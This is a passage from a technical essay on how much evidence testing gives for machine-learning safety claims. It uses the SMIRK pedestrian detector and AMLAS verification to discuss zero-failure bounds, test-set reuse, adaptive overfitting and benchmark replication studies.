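| Data set | Human figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development data | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test data | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
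| Verification data | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

About 80% of the development data went to training and the rest to validation, with frames from the same video kept together. Training and validation therefore contained the same three people, so only the other two sets could show how well the model worked on new people.

The team did little tuning. It chose YOLOv5s, a small and fast standard detector with about 7.5 million parameters, and kept most of the default settings. In the development log, the team recorded one training run of ten passes through the data. It then used the validation data to choose a decision threshold of 0.448, which kept false positives within the limit. The team also learned that the formula for picking a model already contains trade-offs, so everyone on the project needs to agree on it.

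Engineers from another company, who had not helped build the model, led the verification. But their company belonged to the same research project, and all three data sets came from the same simulator, so any unrealistic feature of the simulated images would probably appear in all three.

The table gives the results for the detector alone and, after the slash, with the anomaly detector added.

| Requirement | Limit | Internal test data | Verification data |
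|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.0% / 95.9% | 96.1% / 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.28% / 0.31% | 0.18% / 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.42% / 0.012% | 0.21% / 0.015% |
| Runs of five frames with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.21% / 0.24% | 0.13% / 2.3% |

The first row understates the detector's success, because the team divided by all images, including those that showed only a shape. On the internal test data, the detector alone found 99.8% of the pedestrians.

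SMIRK also had to locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres, and its largest error on either set was about 13 centimetres. The system tests covered the speed requirement of at least ten images per second. The verification team concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements.

The fourth row covers clusters of misses, which a simple average over frames would hide. The paper's written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-frame runs, but its results tables use a limit of 3%. With the anomaly detector, SMIRK scored 2.3% on the verification data, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

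The false positives show that a tuned threshold can fail on new data. It met the false-positive limit on the validation data, but the detector alone exceeded that limit fourfold on the internal test data. The only shape in the development data was a cylinder, which appeared in 0.23% of the images. The internal test data had spheres and cones in about 3% of the images, and the detector mistook roughly one in ten of those within 80 metres for pedestrians. The false-positive rate per image therefore depends heavily on how many shapes the team includes. Real roads have objects such as deer and traffic cones rather than geometric shapes, and the SMIRK team warns that simulated data are particularly limited as examples of things that are not pedestrians.

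The anomaly detector solved this problem by rejecting every shape in both sets. It raised misses within 50 metres only slightly on the internal test data, from 173 to 193, but on the verification data it raised them from 165 to 2,927.

Most of the extra misses were of the man, rising from 54 to 2,600. The only man in the verification data was the construction worker, and the anomaly detector presumably rejected him because he looked unlike anyone in the training data. Misses of the woman rose from 74 to 87, and misses of the child rose from 4,126 to 4,329, most of them beyond the 80 metres that SMIRK has to cover.

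All the extra misses happened within 50 metres. If the worker appears in a third of the close images, as the identical scenarios suggest, SMIRK missed him in about 9% of the close images that show him. SMIRK still passed, because the 7% limit applies to all pedestrians together and its overall rate was 3.2%. But SMIRK is also required to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance. The paper names children as the most troublesome group and shows that they meet the limits, with misses in only 0.81% of close images, a far lower rate than the worker's.

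Missing some frames does not always cause a collision. In 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian, four of them with the construction worker, SMIRK always braked at the first opportunity. It avoided a collision in 23, and in the other two the pedestrian had started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. These results are reassuring, but four drives with the construction worker are too few to rule out a problem that affects about one close frame in eleven, especially as SMIRK permanently ignores an object once the anomaly detector has rejected it.

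### Reusing the internal test data

Hawkins and colleagues expect developers to create and test models many times to find the best one. They also class any exposure of the internal test data to the development process as data leakage. This is hard to avoid after the first candidate model, as their bright-sunlight example showed.

Neither version of AMLAS prescribes a statistical correction for this reuse or requires developers to record how many candidates they ran on the internal test data. An assessor would need that number to judge how much luck could have contributed to a pass. After forty candidates, one may pass mainly by chance, as in the coin-tossing example. Recording every internal test run in the development log would take almost no effort.

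The structure of the safety case addresses this objection. Hawkins and colleagues rely on the verification evidence to show that the model meets its requirements, and use the evidence about data and learning to increase confidence in that result. A candidate that passed the internal test by luck should fail on the hidden data. The company would then lose time, but it would not release an unsafe car.

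This is a good answer for the first candidate that reaches verification, if the data really were hidden and there were enough of them, but it is weaker for the next candidate. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, advise that reports of a failed requirement should contain enough information for someone to fix the cause. Paterson and colleagues likewise have the team study the conditions under which the model failed, then revise the requirements or collect more data. This is sensible engineering, but it also gives the developers information about the hidden set. Neither version includes a step for collecting new verification data before the team tries again.

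SMIRK's log describes only one training run, so we cannot judge from it how well AMLAS copes with heavy tuning. The hidden verification data did reveal a problem that the team could not have found with the internal test data, however often they used it, because it contained no construction worker. If the developers added construction workers to the training data and the next candidate passed on the same verification data, this would show that SMIRK had learned to accept that worker, but it might still reject a woman in a long raincoat.

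## What does one test on untouched data prove?

Suppose the carmaker's developers have never seen the verification data. They hand over one frozen candidate, and the testers run it once. The data have not influenced the model, so the result is not biased by tuning to them. It still comes from a limited number of cases, and a short calculation shows how strong a claim they support.

### The zero-failure bound

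For this test, the carmaker sets its limit on encounters instead of frames, so each encounter with a pedestrian counts as one case. It allows at most 1 encounter in 1,000 in which the model recognises the pedestrian too late for the car to brake. The model gets about 5% of single frames wrong, but the camera records each pedestrian in many frames, so a limit this strict is plausible.

If the model's true error rate is p, it handles any one case correctly with probability 1 − p. For n independent cases, these probabilities multiply:

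P(no errors in n cases) = (1 − p)^n

A model with a true error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would get through 100 cases without an error 90% of the time, so a clean run of 100 is almost worthless as evidence. It would get through 1,000 cases 37% of the time, and 2,995 cases just under 5% of the time. After 2,995 clean cases, the testers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 1 in 1,000. For any other limit p, the number of clean cases they need is

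n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

so a limit ten times stricter takes ten times as many cases.

The 95% describes the test procedure. A model that does not meet the limit would pass at most 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that the tested model meets the limit, which also depends on how likely the model was to meet it before the test.

The testers can allow an error if they use more cases. The chance of passing is then the chance of no errors plus the chance of exactly one:

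P(at most one error) = (1 − p)^n + n p (1 − p)^(n−1)

For p = 0.001, this drops to 5% at about 4,740 cases.

### The risk of failing a good model

The bound protects the public from a bad model, but the developers also risk losing a good one. A model with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the limit, will still make at least one error in 2,995 cases about a quarter of the time. Each test in this table gives 95% confidence in the limit of 1 in 1,000:

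| Errors allowed | Cases needed | Chance of failing a model ten times better than the limit | Chance of failing a model twice as good as the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 26% | 78% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 8% | 69% |
| 2 | 6,290 | 3% | 61% |
| 3 | 7,750 | 1% | 54% |

A model only twice as good as the limit fails the test more than half the time in every row. The team should therefore aim well below the limit or run a much larger test.

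The testers must choose a row before they start. If they plan for zero errors, see one, and then extend the test to 4,740 cases hoping to see no more, a model exactly at the limit passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

### A limit that must hold in every condition

A model can meet an overall error limit and still be dangerous in some conditions. Suppose 1% of encounters happen in fog, and the model fails in 5% of those but never in clear weather. Its overall error rate is 1 in 2,000, which meets the limit, but its error rate in fog is fifty times the limit. A random sample of 2,995 encounters would include only about 30 in fog.

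The number of cases grows quickly if the limit has to hold in each condition separately. The AMLAS stop-sign example has 1,728 combinations, so 2,995 error-free cases for each would total 5.2 million. Another AMLAS road-sign example has 16,856 combinations of sign, weather, time and occlusion, which would take about 50 million. The stop-sign detector would also need a true error rate of about 1 in 7.5 million to have an even chance of passing all 1,728 tests without an error.

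Accepting a weaker limit in each combination requires far fewer test cases. A limit of 10% needs only 29 cases without an error per combination, or about 50,000 for all 1,728 combinations. Even then, a detector with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 everywhere would fail in about 50 combinations by chance, so the testers would need a rule for handling those failures.

The US National Academies' review *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends dividing the operating conditions into scenarios and measuring the error rate in each. Scenarios in which a failure does more harm get stricter limits. This focuses testing on the most harmful failures, but someone still has to decide how finely to divide the conditions, because a detector can do well in rain and at night but badly on rainy nights.

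### What the calculation assumes

The formula multiplies probabilities, which is correct only if the cases are independent. The carmaker's 20,000 locked frames come from 100 drives, and a model that misses a woman in one frame will probably miss her in the next. If the team counts drives instead of frames, 100 drives without a failure support only the claim that fewer than 3% of drives contain one.

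The cases must also come from the conditions in which people will use the model. *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation* (Keevers, 2019), a report for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, collects examples of models that scored well until conditions changed. One was Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu activity from people's searches. It reproduced the official US figures in 2007, but no test on the older data could have revealed that it would get the timing and intensity of outbreaks wrong between 2009 and 2012. It may have made these errors because the search engine and people's habits had changed.

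Sometimes the developers have not decided what "new data" means. In Keevers's example, a model predicts students' marks. Leaving out individual students shows how well it predicts marks for new students at schools it already knows, while leaving out whole schools shows how well it predicts marks at new schools. Similarly, the carmaker's split by drive tests the model on new drives. If the company plans to sell the car in another country, it needs to test the model on drives from that country.

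Wrong labels can distort the result in either direction. If 1% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect model will appear to make about 30 errors in 2,995 cases and fail. More dangerously, if both the labeller and the model miss a person half hidden by a van, the testers count the miss as a correct answer. In medicine the label may be disputed, and Keevers suggests treating test accuracy in such cases as a check of consistency rather than correctness.

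Finally, the result applies only to the model the testers ran. If the developers retrain it or change its threshold, they have a new model that has not been tested on untouched data.

Keevers concludes that cross-validation should be an initial assessment, followed by monitoring in use, and recommends better-designed data collection and written disclosure of every analysis the developers ran. The list of problems comes from an unsystematic survey of the literature, so it does not show how common each one is. Most of these problems would undermine any test on held-out data, and Keevers says that many of the arguments also apply to confidence intervals. The result from the 2,995 clean cases is therefore just as vulnerable to these problems.

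### Representative and challenging samples

AMLAS verification data includes hard cases, so we can't assume that it reflects ordinary use. Suppose a model fails in 8% of encounters on foggy nights and 0.1% of all others, and that 1% of real encounters happen on foggy nights. If half of the verification cases are from foggy nights, the measured error rate will be about 4%, but the true error rate in use will be about 0.18%.

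The testers could correct for this by weighting each condition by how common it is on the road. That works if they know how common each condition is and drew the cases at random within it. Testers who are trying to break the model instead pick specific cases, such as a foggy night with a broken street lamp and a pedestrian in a dark coat, and nobody knows how often those occur.

A representative sample, by contrast, can miss rare situations. If one kind of encounter makes up 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 2,995 encounters will contain no example of it about three times in four, so a model that always fails in that situation could still pass.

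A safety case therefore needs both a representative sample, to support the claim about the error rate, and a challenging sample, to find faults that the representative one would probably miss. The testers should report the two results separately, because their average doesn't correspond to any real driving conditions. Passing every challenging case doesn't show that a model has a low error rate, since the testers may not have thought of the cases it would fail.

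### Very low failure rates

Showing that a model's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes a few thousand test cases. Some equipment in civil aircraft must fail less than once in a billion hours. By the same formula, showing this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single unit.

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, made this argument about ordinary software in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten. Stopping at the first failure would also leave a large risk of accepting a bad system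 or rejecting a good one.

They then asked whether engineers could save time by extrapolating. In a reliability growth model, engineers fix each fault they find, record how the failure rate falls, and project the trend forward. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Extrapolating is even harder to justify for a neural network, because retraining it to fix one failure can cause others.

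*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how many miles self-driving cars must be driven to test their safety. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. To estimate the cars' death rate to within 20%, the same fleet would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years.

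Reported injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough. The time needed also depends on the size of the fleet. At the same pace, 5,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in three months. But a company with 5,000 cars on public roads has already made the decision the evidence was meant to support. The miles also can't be combined to support a single claim unless the software stays the same throughout.

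Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about software generally. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they found the basic message still valid, but complained that people had wrongly quoted them as setting a fixed numerical limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. What testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, and the main doubt was now whether the simulator and the program that judges the answers could be trusted.

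Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, because nobody in it claims that a feasible test could show a failure rate of one per billion hours for a complex system before anyone has used it.

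### Evidence to add to the test

The pedestrian model does not need to reach such rates alone, because the limit on deaths applies to the whole car. The model's own limit may be loose enough to test. Engineers have proposed several ways to relate the two limits.

One is to count what they already knew before the test. Conservative Bayesian inference does this without asking an assessor for a complete set of prior beliefs. Suppose earlier evidence makes the assessor 90% confident that the model's true error rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The calculation puts the other 10% in the least favourable place, just above the limit of 1 in 1,000, where a bad model is most likely to pass unnoticed. After n clean cases, the assessor's confidence that the model meets the limit is at least

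0.9 × 0.9999^n / (0.9 × 0.9999^n + 0.1 × 0.999^n)

This reaches 95% confidence after 830 clean cases. If the assessor had started with 50% confidence instead of 90%, it would take 3,270. A strong prior therefore saves most of the testing when the limit is modest, but for a limit of one failure in a billion hours, starting at 90% would still require 830 million hours of testing.

The 90% also needs justification, which usually comes from good engineering practice. But Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence of how much recommended practices improve software. Even engineers who relied on the same safety standard could not agree on what following it showed about reliability. Validation scores are also poor evidence, because the team chose the model for its high scores.

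Redundancy is the standard solution in hardware. If a car brakes when either of two detectors finds a pedestrian, and each detector independently misses 1 in 1,000, both miss only 1 in a million. The carmaker could support the 1-in-1,000 limit for each detector with 2,995 test cases without a miss, whereas testing the pair directly would require three million.

The calculation depends heavily on the detectors' misses being independent. Suppose fog accounts for 1% of encounters, and each detector misses 5% of pedestrians in fog and about 0.05% otherwise. Each still misses about 1 in 1,000 overall. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather, both will miss about 1 in 40,000, which is 25 times worse than the 1 in 1,000,000 found by multiplying their overall rates. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to separately written versions of a program. Engineers would need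 the same impossible amount of testing to show by experiment that such versions fail independently at very low rates.

How the car combines the detectors also matters. Braking when either one detects something reduces misses but adds false alarms. SMIRK brakes only when its radar and camera agree, which reduces false alarms but adds misses.

A run-time monitor checks each input while the car is driving and switches to a safer behaviour when the input looks unfamiliar. This could cover situations that no one tested, if the monitor recognises them as unfamiliar. But according to the National Academies, a network learns only the features it needed for its training task, so a new object that differs in some other respect can look familiar to it. Engineers can measure a monitor's error rate on new objects they have collected, but before release they can't check whether those resemble the new objects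 the car will meet. Monitors also sometimes reject inputs they should accept, as when SMIRK's anomaly detector rejected the construction worker.

Formal verification uses a program to prove mathematically, without sampling, that a network's output stays correct for every input in a defined set, such as every version of an image in which no pixel changes by more than a small amount. According to the National Academies, researchers compare the leading methods on small networks and small images, which leaves the methods "orders of magnitude behind" current perception models. Most of the properties they can prove are also not the ones a car needs. Fog changes many pixels by more than a small amount, and nobody has a mathematical definition of an image that contains a pedestrian.

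The National Academies conclude that for now engineers have to rely on testing to verify machine-learning components, and that current components fall short of safety-critical standards. They blame methods that achieve a low average error by doing worse on rare cases, and call for components that keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their operating conditions. They also want developers to keep collecting the new situations their systems encounter on the road and to retrain on them. A car on open roads probably does need this, but each retraining produces a new model, whose count of clean cases starts at zero.

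## Why does repeated tuning against a test set weaken the evidence?

Each time the carmaker's team retrains, it has another model to test. New labelled cases are expensive, so the team has good reason to reuse the test set. Testing many candidates on one set makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, even if nobody acts on the results. If the developers use the results to build the next candidate, luck can distort the outcome far more.

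### The best of twenty scores

Suppose the team has 2,000 independent internal test cases and runs 20 candidates on them. Every candidate has a true error rate of 5%, so each gets about 100 cases wrong. The exact number varies by chance, and the standard error measures by how much:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.05 × 0.95 / 2,000) = 0.49 percentage points

A single candidate will therefore usually score between 4% and 6%.

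With this many cases, the scores closely follow a bell curve, so the best of 20 scores behaves like the most extreme of 20 random draws from that curve. If Φ(z) is the chance that one draw lies below z, the chance that all 20 do is Φ(z)²⁰. The average value of the largest draw under this formula is 1.87. By symmetry, the lowest of the 20 measured error rates is on average 1.87 standard errors below the true one:

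5% − 1.87 × 0.49% ≈ 4.1%

With 100 candidates, the multiplier is 2.51 and the best score averages 3.8%. The first 20 candidates lower that average by 0.9 points and the next 80 by only another 0.3, so even a modest amount of tuning causes most of the drop.

In practice some candidates are better than others. Suppose their true error rates vary around 5% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. Of 20 candidates, the one with the lowest test error would on average have a test error of about 3.7% and a true error rate of about 4.3%. It would be better than the average candidate, but about half of its apparent improvement would be luck.

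Real candidates also share many of their mistakes, because they learn from the same data. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) compared five well-known image networks from different years. For at most 25% of ImageNet images, the networks differed in whether they were right. This overlap reduces how much luck can improve the best score. If any two of the 20 candidates share about four-fifths of their errors, the best score averages 4.6% instead of 4.1%.

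### Twenty chances to pass

The same thing happens with a pass mark. In the zero-failure test of 2,995 encounters, a model with a true error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing. Suppose the testers run 20 such models on the same verification data, and the models make their errors independently. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Statisticians call the probability of wrongly passing at least one unacceptable candidate the family-wise error. The testers wanted to keep it at 5%.

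Because real candidates are not independent, the testers need a calculation that works however much their errors overlap. The union bound provides one. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, because adding them up counts an outcome twice if two of the events happen together. For k candidates exactly at the limit p,

P(at least one passes) ≤ k × (1 − p)^n

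To keep this below 5%, the testers give each candidate a chance of only 0.05/k. This is the Bonferroni correction. Solving for the number of cases gives

n = ln(0.05 / k) / ln(1 − p) ≈ (3 + ln k) / p

For 20 candidates, ln k is also about 3, so the test needs about 5,990 cases, twice as many as for one candidate. A list of 100 candidates needs about 7,600 cases, and a list of a million needs about 16,800. If the team fixes the list in advance, the number of cases grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so testing many more candidates takes relatively few extra cases.

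A similar formula applies when the team wants to measure error rates instead of passing or failing models. In their paper on machine-learning competitions, Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard result for k models fixed in advance:

P(any measured error rate is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k × e^(−2ε²n)

Renggli and colleagues use a one-sided version. Measuring accuracy to within one percentage point with 99.99% reliability then requires about 46,000 labelled cases for one model and about 63,000 for 32 models.

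The correction also makes good models more likely to fail the test. For a model whose error rate is a tenth of the limit, the chance of failing rises from 26% to 45% when the test grows to 5,990 cases.

### When each candidate depends on earlier results

Developers usually test one model, look at the result and then decide what to try next, rather than fixing a list of models in advance. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives hyper-parameter tuning as a prominent example of this habit. Over-fitting that results from using a test set to guide later choices is called adaptive over-fitting.

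The union bound relies on each model having only a 5% or 0.25% chance of passing by luck, which is true only of a model chosen without help from the test data. If the data had been different, the results would have been different and the team would have built other models. The calculation therefore has to include those models as well as the 20 that the team actually tested.

A tree shows how many candidates the team could build. The first candidate is at the root, with one branch for each result it could get. Each branch leads to the candidate that the team would build after seeing that result, which has its own branches, and so on. If the developers' decisions depend only on earlier results, or on random choices unrelated to the test data, the whole tree is fixed before anyone runs a test, even though the team will follow only one path through it. The union bound then applies to every candidate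 in the tree, so the testers can replace k with the number of candidates in the tree.

If the developers learn only that a candidate failed, and testing stops at the first pass, the tree has no side branches. The second candidate is what they would build after one failure, the third after two, and so on up to 20. The tree is therefore a list of 20 candidates, and 5,990 test cases are still enough even though the developers react to every result. Renggli and colleagues describe this arrangement and admit that the answer may seem counter-intuitive. However, the testers need a new test set as soon as one candidate passes.

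Testing of medical software often has to continue after a pass, because developers keep improving a product that is already in use. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) addresses the reuse of test data in this situation, since large, good test sets are hard to obtain in medicine. If developers learn only whether each update passed, each result can lead to two different next models, so T updates produce a tree of 2^T − 1 possible models, or about a million for 20 updates.

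If the testers report the exact number of errors, the tree grows much faster. With n test cases, there are n + 1 possible results each time, so up to (n + 1)^19 different models could be the twentieth candidate. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* uses the same count, as the exponent k − 1 in its 2019 analysis shows. The number of cases now appears on both sides of the equation:

n ≈ (3 + 19 × ln(n + 1)) / p

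Trying values of n gives about 238,000 cases, because ln(238,000) is about 12.4 and 19 × 12.4 + 3 is about 238.

| What the developers learn after each test | Models in the tree | Cases needed for a limit of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until all 20 tests are over | 20 | 5,990 |
| "Fail", with testing stopped at the first pass | 20 | 5,990 |
| "Pass" or "fail", with testing continued after a pass | About 1 million | 16,850 |
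| One of three grades of failure, with testing stopped at the first pass | About 1.7 billion | 24,260 |
| The exact number of errors | About 10^102 | 238,000 |

Dwork and colleagues prove the general rule behind these numbers. If a model fixed in advance has a probability β of getting a misleading result, then for a model chosen after earlier results,

P(misleading result) ≤ (number of possible sets of earlier results) × β

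One bit of information, such as a pass or fail, doubles the number of possibilities. At a limit p of 1 in 1,000, each extra bit requires ln(2)/p, or about 693, more test cases. An exact error count can carry almost 18 bits, so it requires many more additional test cases than a plain "fail".

A list of the failed cases contains even more information. With n cases there are 2^n possible lists, so no number of cases satisfies the bound. This makes sense because developers who know which images their model got wrong could store the right answers. Engineers need failure reports to repair a model, but those reports can make the test set useless for judging the repaired model.

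The figure of 238,000 is a worst-case bound and does not predict how much over-fitting will happen. The bound allows for every possible error count, including absurd ones, and assumes that every model in the tree is exactly at the limit and that no two of them would pass by luck on the same test data. It is about twice the number of cases needed to test each of the 20 candidates on fresh data, which is about 120,000. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) notes that using fresh data every time usually requires a huge number of samples too.

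Feng and colleagues likewise object that a plain Bonferroni correction doesn't account for the similarity between successive versions of a model, and that it reserves much of the permitted error for versions nobody is likely to build. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* shows that similarity can tighten the bound even when developers adapt to the scores. In one of its examples, where the ordinary bound allows *k* tests, the same test set supports about *k*². The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) also says that the worst-case analyses may be too conservative.

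### Better scores without a better model

The worst case can arise in practice. Blum and Hardt show how someone can get an impressive result using only the scores. In a typical competition, entrants submit answers for cases whose labels the organiser keeps secret. A public leaderboard shows each entry's score on some of those cases, and the organiser uses the rest for the final ranking. Blum and Hardt's experiment had 12,000 cases with yes-or-no labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score.

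The attacker knows nothing about the cases and proceeds as follows:

1. Submit k lists of random answers. Each list has an expected error rate of 50%, but by chance most will be a little above or below that on the 4,000 scored cases.
2. Read the public score of each list, which the leaderboard rounds to five decimal places.
3. Keep the lists with an error rate of 50% or less, which is about half of them.
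4. For each case, take the answer that most of the kept lists give, and submit these majority answers as a new list.

On average, a kept list is right on about 50.6% of the scored cases. The advantage over chance is tiny, but every kept list was selected for agreeing with the same hidden labels, so these advantages add up in the majority vote while much of the randomness cancels out. With 1,000 random lists, the final list should be wrong on about 39% of the 4,000 scored cases. It should still be wrong on about half of the other 8,000 cases, because the leaderboard scores contain no information about their labels.

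This is far more than simple selection can achieve, as the best of 1,000 lists would show an error rate of about 47%. For any 1,001 lists fixed in advance, the union bound gives 95% confidence that none will show an error rate below 46.4%. The attack gets far below this even though 1,000 of its lists are fixed in advance and only the last one depends on the scores. A single adaptive step can therefore invalidate the calculation.

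Blum and Hardt prove that, with probability at least two-thirds, the attack lowers the measured error rate below 50% by at least a constant times √(k/n). Rounding the scores a little does not prevent the attack, because the proof still works if each score is wrong by up to 1/√n, which is about 1.6 percentage points here. Hiding the test images wouldn't prevent it either, because an attacker could submit programs that calculate a random-looking answer from each image's pixels.

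Ordinary tuning can resemble this attack, even though no carmaker would submit random answers. Suppose a team tries many small changes, keeps each one that lowers the error on the internal test data, and combines them in the next model. Some changes will be real improvements, and others will help only on those test cases. Combining them adds up both kinds of gain, and the team can't tell from the score how much of the improvement is real.

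Statisticians knew of a similar effect long before these competitions. In Freedman's paradox, an analyst fits an equation to data in which the outcome is unrelated to any of the variables. The analyst then drops the variables that look unimportant and refits the equation to the same data. Each step looks like normal practice, but the remaining variables now appear to have a statistically significant connection with the outcome. Dwork and colleagues based an experiment on this example and found that reusing held-out data in the standard way produced the same kind of over-fitting.

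The risk of misleading scores also depends on the task. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) finds that, in the worst case, the number of tests needed to produce a given bias grows at least in proportion to the number of possible answers. A yes-or-no pedestrian model is therefore more exposed to this bias than a model that sorts images into a thousand categories. The same paper notes that the best ImageNet models have held up rather well on newly collected images despite heavy reuse of the old test set, so the worst case is a poor guide to typical results.

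### The main results on adaptive data analysis

Adaptive data analysis is the research field that studies these problems. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, an overview of their work, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues treat each test as a question about an average. An error rate is the average of scores that are 1 for each case the model gets wrong and 0 for each case it gets right. An analyst asks m questions and wants every answer to be within a tolerance τ of the true average. The number of cases needed depends on how the analyst chooses the questions and what the answers reveal.

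| Questions | Answers | How the number of cases grows | Effect of going from 20 to 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Exact averages | log m / τ² | About 2.5 times as many cases |
| Chosen after earlier answers | Exact averages | In proportion to m, in the worst case | 100 times as many |
| Chosen after earlier answers | Averages with random noise added | √m × (log m)^(3/2) / τ^(5/2) | About 40 times as many |

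These formulas leave out constant factors, so they show how fast the required number of cases grows but not how many the carmaker should collect. The second row is consistent with the boosting attack. If the bias can reach √(k/n), the team must increase the number of cases in proportion to the number of tests to keep the bias the same.

Adding noise to the answers makes them more reliable. Each noisy answer is slightly less accurate, but it also reveals less about the chance features of the test set, so the analyst has less opportunity to choose a model that fits those features.

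The third row relies on differential privacy, which researchers originally developed to protect personal data. A procedure is differentially private if changing any one case hardly affects the probability of any result. In the simplest version, for two data sets S and S′ that differ in one case, and any set of possible results,

P(result from S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from S′)

A small ε means that no single case has much influence. Dwork and colleagues prove that a model chosen by such a procedure can't over-fit by much:

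P(measured and true averages differ by more than ε) ≤ 6 × e^(−ε²n)

This guarantee is almost as good as the one for a model fixed in advance, even though the procedure used the data to choose the model. Later methods for reusing a test set, such as Thresholdout and the Ladder, build on the idea of limiting how much each answer reveals about the test set.

Dwork and colleagues also have a procedure that answers a number of questions nearly exponential in the size of the data set, but it is too slow to be practical. Other researchers have shown that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast procedure can correctly answer many more than n² questions of this general kind. Dwork and colleagues explain that this result assumes an adversary who already knows the true distribution of the data and picks questions to cause mistakes, which is a much harder situation than the one facing a team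 tuning a pedestrian detector.

### The confidence level in a safety case

Suppose the carmaker's safety case reports 2,995 encounters without an error and claims 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 1 in 1,000. The claim is correct if the model was the first candidate tested on those encounters, but the confidence level is wrong if it was the twentieth, even though the report could contain the same numbers. Dwork and colleagues stress that a confidence interval is valid only if the analyst chose the analysis without examining the data.

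The next table shows the actual confidence level when developers learn only that earlier candidates failed and stop at the first pass. The middle column assumes that candidates exactly at the limit make their errors independently. The right-hand column gives the confidence level that the union bound guarantees without that assumption.

| Candidates the team was prepared to test | Confidence if errors are independent | Guaranteed confidence |
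|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 77% | 75% |
| 10 | 60% | 50% |
| 20 | 36% | 0% |

A guaranteed confidence of 0% means that the test alone can no longer rule out that an unacceptable model passed by luck. It does not mean that the model is unsafe, or even that it probably exceeds the limit. If the candidates are very similar, the real confidence level is higher, but the testers would need to measure how much the candidates' errors overlap before they could claim it.

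If the company kept good records, an assessor can still make a weaker claim from the same 2,995 clean encounters. The assessor puts the size of the tree into the union bound and calculates the limit that the data support with 95% confidence. With up to 20 candidates, that limit is about 1 in 500 if the developers learned only that each earlier candidate had failed. It is about 1 in 180 if they learned whether each candidate had passed and continued after a pass. If they saw the exact number of errors each time, it is about 1 in 20, fifty times weaker than the original claim.

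The records must therefore show what the developers learned from the tests as well as how many they ran. They must also include informal checks, copies of the model saved for early stopping, and earlier projects whose results influenced the new model. Renggli and colleagues built a system that automatically counts the uses of a test set and alerts developers that they need a new one when the agreed number runs out. If the company kept no count, the assessor can't work out the number the formula needs from the model, the test data or the final score.

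## How large is the effect in practice?

The worst-case bounds allow far more over-fitting than researchers usually find. They have measured it by collecting new test data for old benchmarks, comparing the public and hidden scores of competition entries, and deliberately tuning models on test data. A benchmark is a public data set with a fixed test set, used to compare models.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

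In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which researchers had been using for almost ten years. They returned to the original sources of the photographs, copied the original labelling instructions, and collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They then ran a wide range of published models on the new images.

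Every model did worse on the new test sets, though the models' ranking hardly changed. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The drop could have come from a decade of tuning to the same images, or the new images could have been harder. To distinguish these explanations, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. If over-fitting were the cause, the newer models should have lost the most accuracy, because they came after more rounds of tuning, but they tended to lose less. Each point gained on the old test set came with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet.

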